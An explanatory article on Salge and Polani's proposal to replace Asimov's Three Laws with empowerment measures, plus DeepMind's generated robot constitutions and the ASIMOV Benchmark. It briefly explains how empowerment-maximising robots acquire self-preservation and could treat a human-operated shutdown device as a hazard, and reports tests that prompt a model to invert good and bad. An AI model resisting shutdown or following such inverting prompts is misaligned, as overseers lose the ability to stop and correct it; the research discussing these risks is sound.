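# Empowerment as a replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics

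## Asimov's Three Laws and the measure called empowerment

In artificial intelligence and robotics, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what that agent later senses. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a person or a robot. Empowerment is measured in bits, and a higher value means, roughly, that the agent can reliably bring about a larger number of different outcomes. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, proposed this measure as a general guide for robots that share homes and workplaces with people. Both were artificial-life researchers at the University of Hertfordshire in England. A robot built on their plan would try to keep three values high: the person's empowerment, its own empowerment, and how much the person's actions can affect what the robot senses.

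The rules they wanted to replace come from fiction. Isaac Asimov wrote them for the robots in his short stories, and according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* the First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, before Asimov stated the full set in "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. The Laws are:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it let one "come to harm" by failing to act.
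2. A robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot "must protect its own existence", so far as this conflicts with neither the First Law nor the Second.

The Laws are listed in strict order of priority. A robot must refuse a command to hurt someone. It must walk into a furnace if a person tells it to, because obedience outranks self-preservation, and it must do so without being told if that is the only way to save a life.

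"Runaround" describes a case where this goes wrong. Powell and Donovan have come to Mercury to restart an abandoned mining station, and they need selenium to keep their life support working. Donovan sends a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool, which is dangerous to the robot (because of a toxic gas, in The Conversation's retelling). Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its Third Law, and Donovan had given the order casually. Speedy retreats when it gets close to the pool, because self-protection outweighs the order there, and turns back once it is far enough away for the order to outweigh self-protection, so it ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two balance. Powell finally walks out into the lethal heat, and the First Law makes Speedy come to save him.

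On a strict reading of the Laws, this deadlock cannot happen. The order outranks the robot's safety, so Speedy should have gone in and perhaps been destroyed. The deadlock occurs only because Speedy's Laws have strengths as well as ranks, and a strong Third Law can offset a weak instance of the Second. Asimov never had to define what those strengths measured, but anyone who wants a real robot to weigh a person's safety against an order, or against its own survival, would have to do so.

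Asimov thought there was nothing remarkable in the Laws. In *Guest Commentary* (1981), written for the home-computer magazine *Compute!*, he argued that they apply to every tool people use. A knife has a handle to protect its user, a sharp edge to do its job, and a tough material so that it neither snaps nor goes dull. He found the same three requirements, in the same order, in the United States Constitution. Salge and Polani summarise them as safety, compliance and robustness. Asimov's own word for the second was closer to effectiveness, which fits a knife better because a knife doesn't take orders. For a robot that works by taking orders, the two are nearly the same. Salge and Polani kept these requirements but replaced the wording of the Laws with empowerment, a quantity that Polani and colleagues had worked out twelve years earlier for a quite different purpose.

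### Options, counted in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) to address a problem that living things face. Evolution corrects animals' mistakes mostly through death, which is slow and uninformative feedback. An animal would benefit from a quicker, local signal that one situation is better than another, even when it has no particular goal.

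Nature has many such signals, but each is specific to the organism that uses it. A second paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment*, lists the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argue that more of each means more options. Sugar gives the bacterium time to move elsewhere and reproduce, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money opens up more activities. Players of the board game Othello similarly came to value "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, as a sign of a good position. The paper's slogan for the general principle is "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

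Researchers have not settled whether animals behave as if they followed this principle. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say that none of the first eight years of work conclusively supports the biological hypothesis. Robot designers can set the question aside, because a measure of options may be useful in a machine even if it never evolved in animals.

Counting the available actions does not measure an agent's options, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. A measure must also define what counts as a different result. Turning a page with the left hand instead of the right leaves the same page open but feels different in the hands. Klyubin and his co-authors counted only differences that the agent itself can sense. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire,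 but if the patient never perceives any effect of it, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

Salge and colleagues formalize this by describing an agent's life as a loop of time steps. At each step the agent gets a sensor reading and takes an action. The action changes the state of the world, which produces the next reading. To evaluate its options, the agent needs a forward model, which predicts the probabilities of what it will sense after each possible action. The model need not describe the whole world, only how the next few actions would affect the next few readings. But a value computed from a poor model is a poor estimate, and they distinguish the empowerment an agent has from the empowerment it believes it has.

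Two ideas from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for telephone and telegraph lines, turn the forward model into a number. Mutual information is the amount that one thing tells about another. Suppose an observer sees only the agent's later sensor reading and has to work out which action the agent took. If each action leaves its own distinctive reading, the reading tells a great deal; if every action leads to the same reading, it tells nothing. In symbols, with $A$ for the action and $S'$ for the later reading,

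$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely readings have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to tell them apart. The first term measures how varied the readings are overall. The second measures how much uncertainty about the reading remains once one knows the action, which is the part of the variety that the agent does not control.

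Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, which is a fact about its habits. A person who never leaves the house transmits very little by way of the front door, locked or not. Empowerment is supposed to register the lock and ignore the habit. It therefore uses channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could achieve:

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid r).$$

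Here $r$ is the present state of the world, and $p(a)$ is a distribution over actions, which gives the probability that the agent chooses each one. The maximum is taken over all such distributions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest picturing this as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

The free choice of actions also ensures that empowerment measures only the causal influence of actions on the sensor reading, not mere correlation. People who carry umbrellas on cloudy mornings tend to get rained on later, so umbrella and rain share information although the umbrella doesn't cause the rain. If a coin toss decides whether people carry an umbrella, the link disappears.

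### A robot on a grid

A robot stands on a large square grid. Its five actions are staying put and moving to each of the four neighbouring cells. Its sensor detects which cell it is in, and every action works perfectly. If the robot tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

When actions work perfectly, the second term of the mutual information is zero because the action determines the reading. The remaining term measures the variety of readings and is greatest when all reachable readings are equally likely, so empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the robot can reach. In the open, the robot can reach five readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and have the same result as staying put, which leaves three readings and an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A broken robot gets the same reading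 whatever command its controller sends, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

The corner shows why the formula needs its maximum. If the robot chose all five actions equally often, it would stay in the corner three times out of five, and the reading would carry only 1.37 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it would have to choose its actions so that it ended up in each of the three cells a third of the time.

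The horizon is the number of time steps ahead over which empowerment is computed. With a horizon of two, the robot has 25 possible sequences of actions. In the open, these sequences end in 13 different cells, so the robot's empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. Klyubin and colleagues give the general count for an open grid as 2n² + 2n + 1 cells after n steps.

| Position of the robot | Cells after one step | One-step value (bits) | Cells after two steps | Two-step value (bits) |
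|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Centre of a closed room of 3 × 3 cells | 5 | 2.32 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Broken | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows that a short horizon can miss the difference between a locked room and open floor. The two have the same value when the robot looks one step ahead, because no wall is close enough to block a single move, but their values differ at two steps. A very long horizon can also hide differences between places. In a maze of 100 connected cells, a robot that looks far enough ahead can reach every cell from every other, so the value is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and gives the robot no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" because an all-powerful agent sees no structure in the world.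 The formula doesn't determine the right horizon, so the designer has to choose it.

In the first maze experiment, Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a 10 × 10 maze. With a moderate horizon of ten steps, empowerment tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, so a local calculation captured something about the maze as a whole. Salge and colleagues warn that this cannot hold in general, since a feature just beyond the horizon can change everything, and nobody had worked out the conditions under which it does hold.

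Noise lowers the value even when every cell stays within reach. Suppose a fault in the wheels makes the commands "north" and "south" interchangeable, so that either one sends the robot north half the time and south half the time. The robot can still end up in five different cells, but it can no longer tell from its reading which of the two commands it gave, so for control they count as one. That leaves four distinguishable choices, and the value falls from 2.32 bits to 2. If instead all five commands work but the robot slips at random into one of the other four cells one time in five, the value falls by almost half, to 1.2 bits. If the floor is so slippery that the robot lands in a random cell whatever it does, the value is zero, the same as for a broken robot.

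Empowerment depends on what an agent can sense as well as what it can do. Another of the 2005 experiments places a box on the grid and uses a horizon of five steps. If the box is fixed in place, it gets in the agent's way, and empowerment near it drops slightly, from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now control the box's position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box but can't see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because the measure only counts influence that the agent can sense.

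These numbers hold for a version of the definition in which the agent fixes its actions in advance and only the last sensor reading counts. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a broader version, in which the agent can react to what it sees along the way and the whole path counts. On the open grid, all 25 two-step sequences trace different paths, so the two-step value becomes log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, instead of 3.70. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same sensor, horizon and version of the definition.

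### Scoring a state and choosing an action

The maximum in the formula finds the way of acting that would transmit the most information. Salge and Polani stress that this maximising distribution serves only to compute the value of a state, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it "a device for scoring the state". An agent that maximises empowerment does not act according to this distribution. If it did, a robot in the corner would wander at random among its three reachable cells.

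To choose an action, the robot uses its forward model to predict the state each available action would lead to, computes the empowerment of that state, and takes the action with the highest score. If an action could lead to several states, the robot averages their scores. With a one-step horizon, a robot in the corner gets a score of 1.58 for staying put and 2.00 for moving along either wall, so it moves along a wall. It then steps inward, which scores 2.32. After that, every neighbouring cell away from the walls has the same score, so the measure gives no further direction until the horizon grows or the world changes. In principle a robot could instead score every state of the world and plan a route to the best one, but Salge and Polani regard this as infeasible in general.

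This simple rule can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Salge and Polani point to earlier simulations in which agents following it balanced a pendulum and kept a bicycle upright, though nobody had specified balance as a goal. Upright positions offer more control over what happens next. The rule also produces self-preservation without an added penalty for destruction, because a destroyed agent can affect nothing and its score is zero.

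Salge and Polani use a cliff to illustrate the difference between having an option and using it. An agent may prefer to stand where it could jump off, and still not jump. Suppose the robot on the grid stands beside a drop, and going over the edge would produce a reading that no other action produces. With a one-step horizon, its score is 2.32 bits, the same as on open floor. A railing along the edge would lower the score to 2.00 bits, since one of the moves would then do nothing. The formula counts the drop like any other option, whether or not the outcome is pleasant. When the robot chooses an action, however, it compares the states that would follow. At the bottom it would be broken, with a score of zero, and every other action leads to a better state. Even if it survived the fall and faced only a long climb back, it would have fewer places within reach than it has at the top.

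If the robot's footing is unreliable, it keeps a little further back from the edge, because the chance of a fall lowers the average score of the cells nearest the drop. All of this depends on the forward model. If the model did not include falling, the robot would score the empty air beyond the edge as ordinary floor, at 2.32 bits, and would have no reason to avoid stepping onto it.

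## The case for empowerment in place of the laws

So far the robot has been alone on the grid, but Salge and Polani's 2017 paper is about robots that work beside people as servants, companions and co-workers, and that will meet situations no designer has thought of. They asked what such a robot should do before anyone sets it a task, and argued that any general answer has to meet three needs.

A robot needs initiative. Prepared responses don't help in a situation nobody anticipated, so the robot must be able to form new goals based on its circumstances and its body.

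Empowerment could also give a robot a way to choose between actions that do its job equally well. Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine by either of two corridors in the same time. Its task gives it no reason to prefer one, even if a patient on crutches is coming down the narrower corridor. Salge and Polani wanted a secondary criterion to decide such cases once the main job was secure. They cite a physical robot, described by Leu and colleagues in 2013, that followed a person around a room. Its designers programmed the following behavior directly and used a map of the robot's empowerment to adjust its path, so that it kept away from walls and stayed out of a narrow passage that would have restricted its movement.

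The last is safety at moments when switching the robot off would do harm. The usual safeguard is a kill switch that stops all the motors. Salge (2017), in *Asimov's Laws won't stop robots harming humans*, an essay for general readers, notes that the robots that assemble cars shut down when a person comes near. A self-driving car, however, may have to move to avoid a collision, and a care robot may have to catch an old person who is falling. In a university press release, *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017), Salge adds that a robot that freezes whenever it meets resistance might need to push an object away from someone, clear an escape route, or stand between a person and a hazard.

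Cutting the power makes a stationary arm safe, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. According to *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor's article in Machine Design, the fall can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. In September 2026 Agility Robotics introduced Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that steps aside, stops or sits down when it detects people, as Tangermann reported in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). Digit 5 suggests that engineers can partly meet the need for safety without empowerment, by preparing a set of safe responses. Salge and Polani wanted a principle that would also produce responses nobody had prepared.

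### The trouble with rules in words

Salge and Polani agree with the general sentiment of Asimov's Laws, and think most people would too, but they object to expressing it in language.

To follow the rule "do not harm a human being", a robot has to work out which facts about its surroundings are relevant and connect the word "harm" to its sensor readings. A robot that senses a room through a laser scanner and the turning of its wheels perceives it very differently from a person. Salge and Polani doubted that such a robot and a person could share a language at all, and they wrote that the robots of their day could not turn "protect human life" into behaviour. This argument is more dated than the others, since language models can now read such rules, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes Asimov's Laws among its hand-written robot constitutions.

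The words of the laws would remain ambiguous even if robots understood language better. Lawyers understand language well, yet they argue in court over what counts as harm. The amendments to the United States Constitution are fairly simple sentences, and people have spent decades interpreting them. The Second Law, on obedience, requires even more, because a robot would need to reliably interpret every order that anyone might give, which Salge and Polani point out people can't do either.

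The Laws also have loopholes, and Asimov's robots often satisfy their wording in ways people did not expect. Salge, writing in The Conversation, calls the stories "arguably a deconstruction of the laws". More specific rules work in one context but fail in another. Salge gives the example of "don't push humans", which would make a robot leave a person standing under a falling object. A robot that looked after the person's empowerment would normally avoid pushing people, because a push interferes with what they are doing. It would still push someone out of the way of a falling object, because any injury from the push would be less serious than one from the object.

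Ethical rules for machines can also go out of date. In a podcast interview that Caveat Magister summarised in *An Empowering Robot is an Ethical Robot* (2018), Salge argued that people write such rules to suit present conditions, whereas a principle can adapt as needs change. The summary describes the aim as giving people "more choices, and more beneficial outcomes". The formula covers only the choices, because it counts the outcomes a person could bring about without measuring how good they would be.

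### Three capacities for three laws

With a person on the grid as well as a robot, there are two sets of actions and two sets of sensations. Write $A$ and $S$ for the robot's actions and sensor readings, and $A^h$ and $S^h$ for the person's. Both act on the same world, whose present state is $r$, and a prime again marks a later reading. Salge and Polani use three of the possible pairings:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(r) = \max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h; S^{h\prime} \mid r)$$

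$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{transfer}}(r) = \max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h; S' \mid r)$$

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{robot}}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid r)$$

Each is a channel capacity of the kind already defined for a single agent. Only the two ends of the channel differ.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose later sensations | Nearest law | Behaviour it should encourage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person's | Person's | First: do not harm people or let them come to harm | Protecting the person, removing obstacles, keeping out of the way |
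| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's | Robot's | Second, loosely: obey orders | Staying where the person can affect it, responding reliably |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's | Robot's | Third: protect itself | Staying charged, undamaged and free to move |

Human empowerment measures the person's options, and the robot acts on that measurement. It predicts how each of its possible actions would change the world and looks for the one that leaves the person with the highest empowerment. Suppose the person stands on open floor and the robot occupies an adjacent cell. The robot blocks one of the person's five actions, so the person's one-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 2.00. If the robot moves away, the value returns to 2.32 bits.

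Human empowerment partly covers both halves of the First Law. An injured person can do less and a dead person can do nothing, so a robot that maximises human empowerment has a reason to avoid injuring or killing people and to prevent injuries from other causes. It also has a reason to help people in ways that a ban on harm would not require. In the essay in The Conversation, Salge says that opening a locked door raises a person's empowerment, restraining the person lowers it temporarily, and a serious injury may remove it altogether.

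Salge and Polani cite two lines of research to support using a count of a person's options as a stand-in for their interests. Martin Seligman's work on helplessness holds that people suffer mental health problems when their actions seem to have random results or none. In experiments by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. This is evidence that people do badly without control, but it is weaker support for having a robot maximise their control, since a person may already have plenty of options and want something else.

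To compute the value, the robot has to find the person, know roughly what the person can do, and model what the person can perceive. In a release from the paper's publisher, *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), Polani describes this as having the robot "see the world through the eyes of the human". Salge and Polani admit that this is not trivial, but they think that once a robot can detect people and has even a rough model of how they move and sense, the same formula applies in a kitchen or a hospital.

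The model of the person's senses also determines what the robot protects. If it includes only the person's position, the robot will protect only mobility, and could block the person's view through a window without counting that as a loss. If it includes sight, the view counts too. Salge and Polani suggest including the senses associated with "capabilities worth preserving", so someone still has to judge which capabilities those are. The designer makes that judgment, and people can inspect it before the robot runs, instead of leaving the robot to interpret a word.

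Human empowerment gives the robot no reason to stay near anyone. If the robot is too far away to help or hinder the person within the horizon, every position that far away has the same value, and the robot may drift away permanently. Salge and Polani introduced transfer empowerment partly to prevent this. It measures how much the person's actions can change what the robot senses.

Suppose the robot senses only which cell it occupies. If it ignores the person, its next reading is the same whatever the person does, and the transfer value is zero. If it copies each of the person's five actions, the value is 2.32 bits. The value is still 2.32 bits if the robot copies the person but always swaps north and south, because the measure depends on how consistently the robot responds, not on whether its moves match the person's. If the robot makes a random wrong move one time in five, the value drops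 to 1.2 bits, as it did for the robot that slipped.

When a robot has a high transfer value, the person can affect it whatever the distance between them, which Salge and Polani call "operational proximity". Someone who waves to a robot at the far end of a hall and gets a response is operationally close to it, while someone standing beside a robot that has its cameras off and no other way to detect them is not. If the value falls to zero, nothing the person does affects the robot, so the two cannot cooperate.

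A robot that responds reliably extends what a person can do. Suppose a person cannot leave a chair but can make four different gestures or keep still, and a robot responds to each gesture by moving one cell in a particular direction. The person's position never changes, so their human empowerment is zero if it is measured by position alone. Their transfer empowerment is 2.32 bits, because they can decide which of five cells the robot ends up in. Because the robot always responds in the same way, the person can learn by trial and error what each gesture does. Salge and Polani call such actions "proto-gestures" and expect that people could build a simple command language from them, without the robot having to understand speech.

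This differs from the Second Law. Asimov's robots obey orders they understand, whereas a person has to learn how to steer a robot with high transfer empowerment. But steering doesn't require the robot to interpret correctly any order it is given, the requirement that made the Second Law unworkable.

Running the channel from the robot's actions to the person's sensations would also keep the robot close by, but Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction for two reasons. First, the robot can raise the human-to-robot value by improving its own responses, while the robot-to-human value depends partly on how the person responds to the robot. The robot can't redesign those responses, and the person shouldn't have to change them. Second, the person and the robot can't both fully control the same thing, such as where the robot goes, so a robot that sought to maximise its influence on people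 would have an incentive to take control away from them.

Robot empowerment, the counterpart of the Third Law, is measured as in the single-agent work, treating the person as part of the surroundings. A robot with a flat battery or a jammed wheel can affect little, so the measure favours recharging and staying out of tight corners. Salge and Polani value it for usefulness as well as survival, since a robot that can do many things is ready for many kinds of request. The robot's empowerment can fall near an unpredictable person, so it can conflict with the other two quantities, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

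Together, these quantities meet the needs that Salge and Polani started from. A robot can compute them in any situation for which it has a forward model, and use them to rank its options even without a task. When two actions serve a task equally well, the robot can choose between them by comparing the empowerment that would result from each. It treats stopping like any other action, comparing its predicted result with those of moving aside or catching someone.

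The same formula also works for very different bodies, whereas a written rule that mentions hands would need rewriting for a robot without them. Salge and Polani cite their earlier simulations, with Glackin, of agents that could move and place blocks. Maximising empowerment led the agents to build structures that reflected their particular bodies, without being told what to build.

### A laser, a shutdown distance and a mirror

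In the 2017 paper, Salge and Polani test the two quantities that involve the person's actions, using simulated rooms seen from above. The robot and the person can move continuously, and each senses only its own position. Salge and Polani fix the person at one spot, compute each quantity for every possible position of the robot, and map the results, with lighter shading for higher values. They infer the robot's behaviour from these maps.

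In the first room a laser beam blocks the person's way, but the robot can block the beam without being harmed. The robot has no programmed rules about lasers or personal space. The map of human empowerment is lightest near the right-hand wall, where the beam enters, because a robot there would cut it off and let the person walk through. The map is dark right around the person, because a robot there would be in the way. It is flat far from both the person and the beam, where the robot's exact position doesn't affect what the person can do.

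The light area by the wall becomes pronounced only when the person is close to the beam. The reason can be worked out on the grid by treating the beam as a wall across open floor and having the robot look two steps ahead. A person right beside the beam can reach 9 cells, or 13 if the robot interrupts it, a gain of 0.53 bits. One cell further back, the person can reach 12 cells with the beam on, so the gain is only 0.12 bits. Two cells back, the person cannot get past the beam within two steps even if the robot interrupts it, so the robot gains nothing by moving.

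In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge interpreted the person's approach as "I want to cross this now". It would look that way to an onlooker, but the robot's calculation doesn't estimate what the person wants. The robot would interrupt the beam just as readily for someone who had stopped there to tie a shoelace. That does no harm here, and the robot seems considerate without having to infer anyone's wishes. The missing estimate would matter more if helping took a lot of effort or if the person preferred the barrier to stay up.

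The second simulation maps transfer empowerment for a robot with an ordinary safety device that switches it off whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at about that distance. A robot on the ring stops if the person steps towards it and keeps going if the person steps away, so the person's choice affects where the robot ends up. Further out, the person can't reach the robot in time to make a difference.

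The shutdown device gives the person only crude influence over the robot. If a robot on the grid is about to roll one cell east unless the person comes too close, it can end in only two cells, so the transfer empowerment cannot exceed one bit. Salge and Polani use the device only as a simple stand-in for the richer ways in which a person might affect a robot. Even so, a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would treat the shutdown distance as a hazard, while one that maximised transfer empowerment would have a reason to stay at the edge of that distance, where the person can stop it.

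In the last simulation, the robot copies the direction of the person's movement whenever it has a clear line of sight. Transfer empowerment is now comparatively high wherever the robot can see the person, except close up, where the shutdown device stops the robot from responding. The best positions are at some distance and in full view, where the robot is operationally but not physically close to the person.

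The shutdown device acts on the robot from outside, whether or not the robot has noticed anything. The person influences the mirroring robot through its own sensors and choice of action. It sees the person move, responds, and then senses the result of its response. In both cases the robot can raise the value by standing somewhere else, but only the mirroring robot can also raise it by behaving differently.

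In the simulation, however, Salge and Polani gave the robot its mirroring rule, and the map shows where that rule gives the person most influence. A robot that worked out for itself that it should respond reliably would be stronger evidence for the link with the Second Law. Such a robot was hard to study with their method, which fixes all actions in advance and so cannot formally represent two agents that keep reacting to each other within the horizon. They call a version with reactive sequences important future work.

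### How much the proposal claims

Salge and Polani want to capture the intuitions that make people agree with Asimov's Laws, but they don't expect to reproduce what a robot with the Laws would do. They explicitly deny that the three quantities offer "a complete and sufficient account for ethical robot behavior", and at this stage they treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to whatever job the robot has. They describe their simulations as proofs of principle, and they allow that some other measure of a robot's general motivation might serve the same purpose as empowerment.

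They also limit the proposal to short time horizons. A robot that looks a few steps ahead can stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit, but it cannot recognize the value of something that restricts people now and benefits them years later. They compare this to environmental law, which curtails what people may do in the short run to limit long-term damage. The mathematics allows a horizon of years, but the computation would need new methods, so they recommend the measure for interactions with immediate consequences.

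The idea grew out of work on single agents. In 2013 Salge and colleagues presented empowerment as a motivation for robots that have no specific goal, chiefly because it discourages them from getting stuck. Researchers then had very little experience using it on real robots beyond a basic demonstration on an AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Polani recalled in the university's press release that "as we toyed with the idea" in more complex situations, the group noticed that several of Asimov's goals might be expressed in terms of empowerment.

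Salge, Glackin and Polani first proposed the idea in 2014, in "Empowerment: A Route Towards the Three Laws of Robotics". This was a contribution to a workshop in Freiburg, Germany, on guided self-organisation, the study of how to steer systems that organise themselves (Boedecker, Prokopenko and Riedmiller, 2014). Before the 2017 paper, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton applied similar quantities to a companion character in a computer game. The 2017 paper credits the 2014 contribution with the core of the idea, but its title calls empowerment a "replacement" for the Laws rather than "a route towards" them.

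Scientific American reprinted Salge's essay under an even bolder headline, which began *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans* and went on to announce "a Better Solution". In the essay itself, Salge is more careful. He writes that empowerment "could form the basis" of universal guidelines, and that much work remains before anyone can easily put it on any robot and get safe behaviour from it. He told Quanta Magazine that he and Polani had not yet used a real robot because it is difficult to compute a person's empowerment far ahead in a rich environment.

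The interview raises the concern that a robot seeking influence over the world might sound like exactly what people who worry about AI fear. Salge answered that the robot must also maintain a human partner's empowerment. Pursuing its own empowerment keeps the robot working, and maintaining the partner's as well is supposed to turn that drive to the person's benefit. The interviewer compared the result to a powerful service dog. Salge agreed and said he knew roboticists who deliberately modelled their machines' companionship on dogs.

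Salge's main argument against Asimov for general readers was that perfect protection could be oppressive. The First Law requires robots to prevent harm but doesn't protect freedom, so robots could satisfy it by locking everyone up. In the film *I, Robot*, they try to confine people to minimise overall harm, and Salge recalled an Asimov book in which robots put all the humans into "some kind of safe containers". He told the publisher that "we don't want to be oppressively protected by robots". A robot that maintained people's empowerment would keep them alive, since the dead have none, but it would treat confinement as a loss of empowerment.

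The size of the loss depends on how far ahead the robot looks. With a one-step horizon, it would detect no loss from locking a person in the 3 × 3 room. To detect one in a comfortable container the size of a house, it would need a horizon long enough to reach the walls. But a longer horizon can also favour confinement, as the comparison with environmental law suggests. A robot that looked years ahead might find that locking a person in for a day preserved more options than it took away.

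## The case for rules written in language

Salge and Polani rejected written laws in 2017 partly because robots then could not act on a sentence such as "do not harm a human being". Roboticists had made the same complaint for years. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a Google DeepMind study of March 2025, quotes their response to a 2009 question about building in Asimov's Laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" By the time of the study, a model that handles both language and images could judge from a camera picture whether carrying out an order in that scene would break a written rule.

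Language models remove the objection that a robot cannot connect a rule's words to the situation in front of it. The objections about ambiguity, loopholes and conflicts between rules remain, because they never depended on robots being bad at language. A robot with a language model is in roughly the same position as lawyers, who understand the words of a rule but still argue over what counts as harm.

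Written rules also have advantages over a numerical measure like empowerment. People can read them, argue about them and change them. A factory might add a rule that robots freeze whenever someone comes near, but that rule wouldn't suit a hospital, where robots need to work close to patients. Robots running different models can share one set of rules, and a robot that refuses an order can cite the rule it applied.

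Rules can also cover what human empowerment misses. Reading someone's letters takes away none of their options within the next few steps, but it breaks a rule in one of the DeepMind constitutions that the robot must respect people's privacy and property. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead would not detect the harm in serving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. A rule against it works even if the robot cannot predict the reaction, because whoever wrote the rule already knew what would happen.

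### How a robot constitution works

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of the model's prompt. The prompt then gives a situation and an instruction, usually with a camera image, and asks whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that this was a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards, and proposed turning off the stove first. The DeepMind researchers suggest running this check in a separate "safety brain" that could block commands from the robot's main model, but they did not build one.

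Gemini wrote most of the rules, starting from ordinary pictures of homes and offices. It described a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, good, bad and neutral instructions for each context, and rules to stop a robot from following the bad instructions. The context matters because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. One of the rules is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

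The same process produced the test questions, which the researchers named the ASIMOV Benchmark. They added a set of ethical dilemmas and questions based on 338,265 injury reports that US hospitals collected in 2023. The full collection has almost three million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable, and the scores depend on those labels.

Thousands of rules about chainsaws and stoves overlap and sometimes conflict, so the researchers used a language model to clean them up. In the merging step, the model checks the rules one at a time and keeps each only if it adds something new and raises no ethical problem. In the amending step, the model generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover that case, and repeats. For example, Asimov's First Law, read literally, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery,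 because the first cut injures the patient. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) applied the method to fiction. They asked a language model to recall moments in 824 films, series, novels and science books when a robot or AI made an important decision, and to invent better and worse alternatives. This gave them 9,056 questions and more than 13,000 rules. To build one constitution of 128 rules, they rejected 1,446 candidates for overlap and 579 for ethical problems.

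Some of the loopholes came from the stories. The rule drawn from *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", was "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense". A robot could use this exception to justify hurting people, so the rule was amended, and by the fifth amendment it forbade self-defence that put any human at risk. Asimov had ranked the First Law above the Third for the same reason.

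### Asimov's Laws against generated rules

Both studies score a constitution by how often the model's verdicts match people's. Random guessing would match about half the time. The table gives percentages for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models. In the "misled" columns, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good.

| Constitution | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, misled | SciFi, normal | SciFi, misled |
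|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 79.4 | 23.3 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 91.0 | 70.9 |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0 | 56.5 | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| 128 rules generated from fiction | 83.9 | 79.6 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 85.8 | 81.4 | 91.5 | 92.3 |

Asimov's Laws are only three sentences long and were written as a plot device, but they did surprisingly well. In normal use they scored higher than no constitution on both benchmarks, and on the fiction questions they scored about as well as the long generated lists. The best constitution overall on the ASIMOV Benchmark was a different set of 128 rules, which came from the altered pictures and was amended over ten rounds. It scored 87.7% in normal use, less than three points above Asimov's Laws.

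Both studies acknowledge that the comparison with no constitution is not quite fair. Without a constitution there are no rules to break, so the researchers asked the model whether an instruction was desirable, which is a vaguer question. A one-line constitution called "You Decide" is a better baseline, because the model had to answer the same question about violations with almost no guidance. It scored 76.1% on the ASIMOV Benchmark, nine points below Asimov's Laws, so the content of the Laws seems to help.

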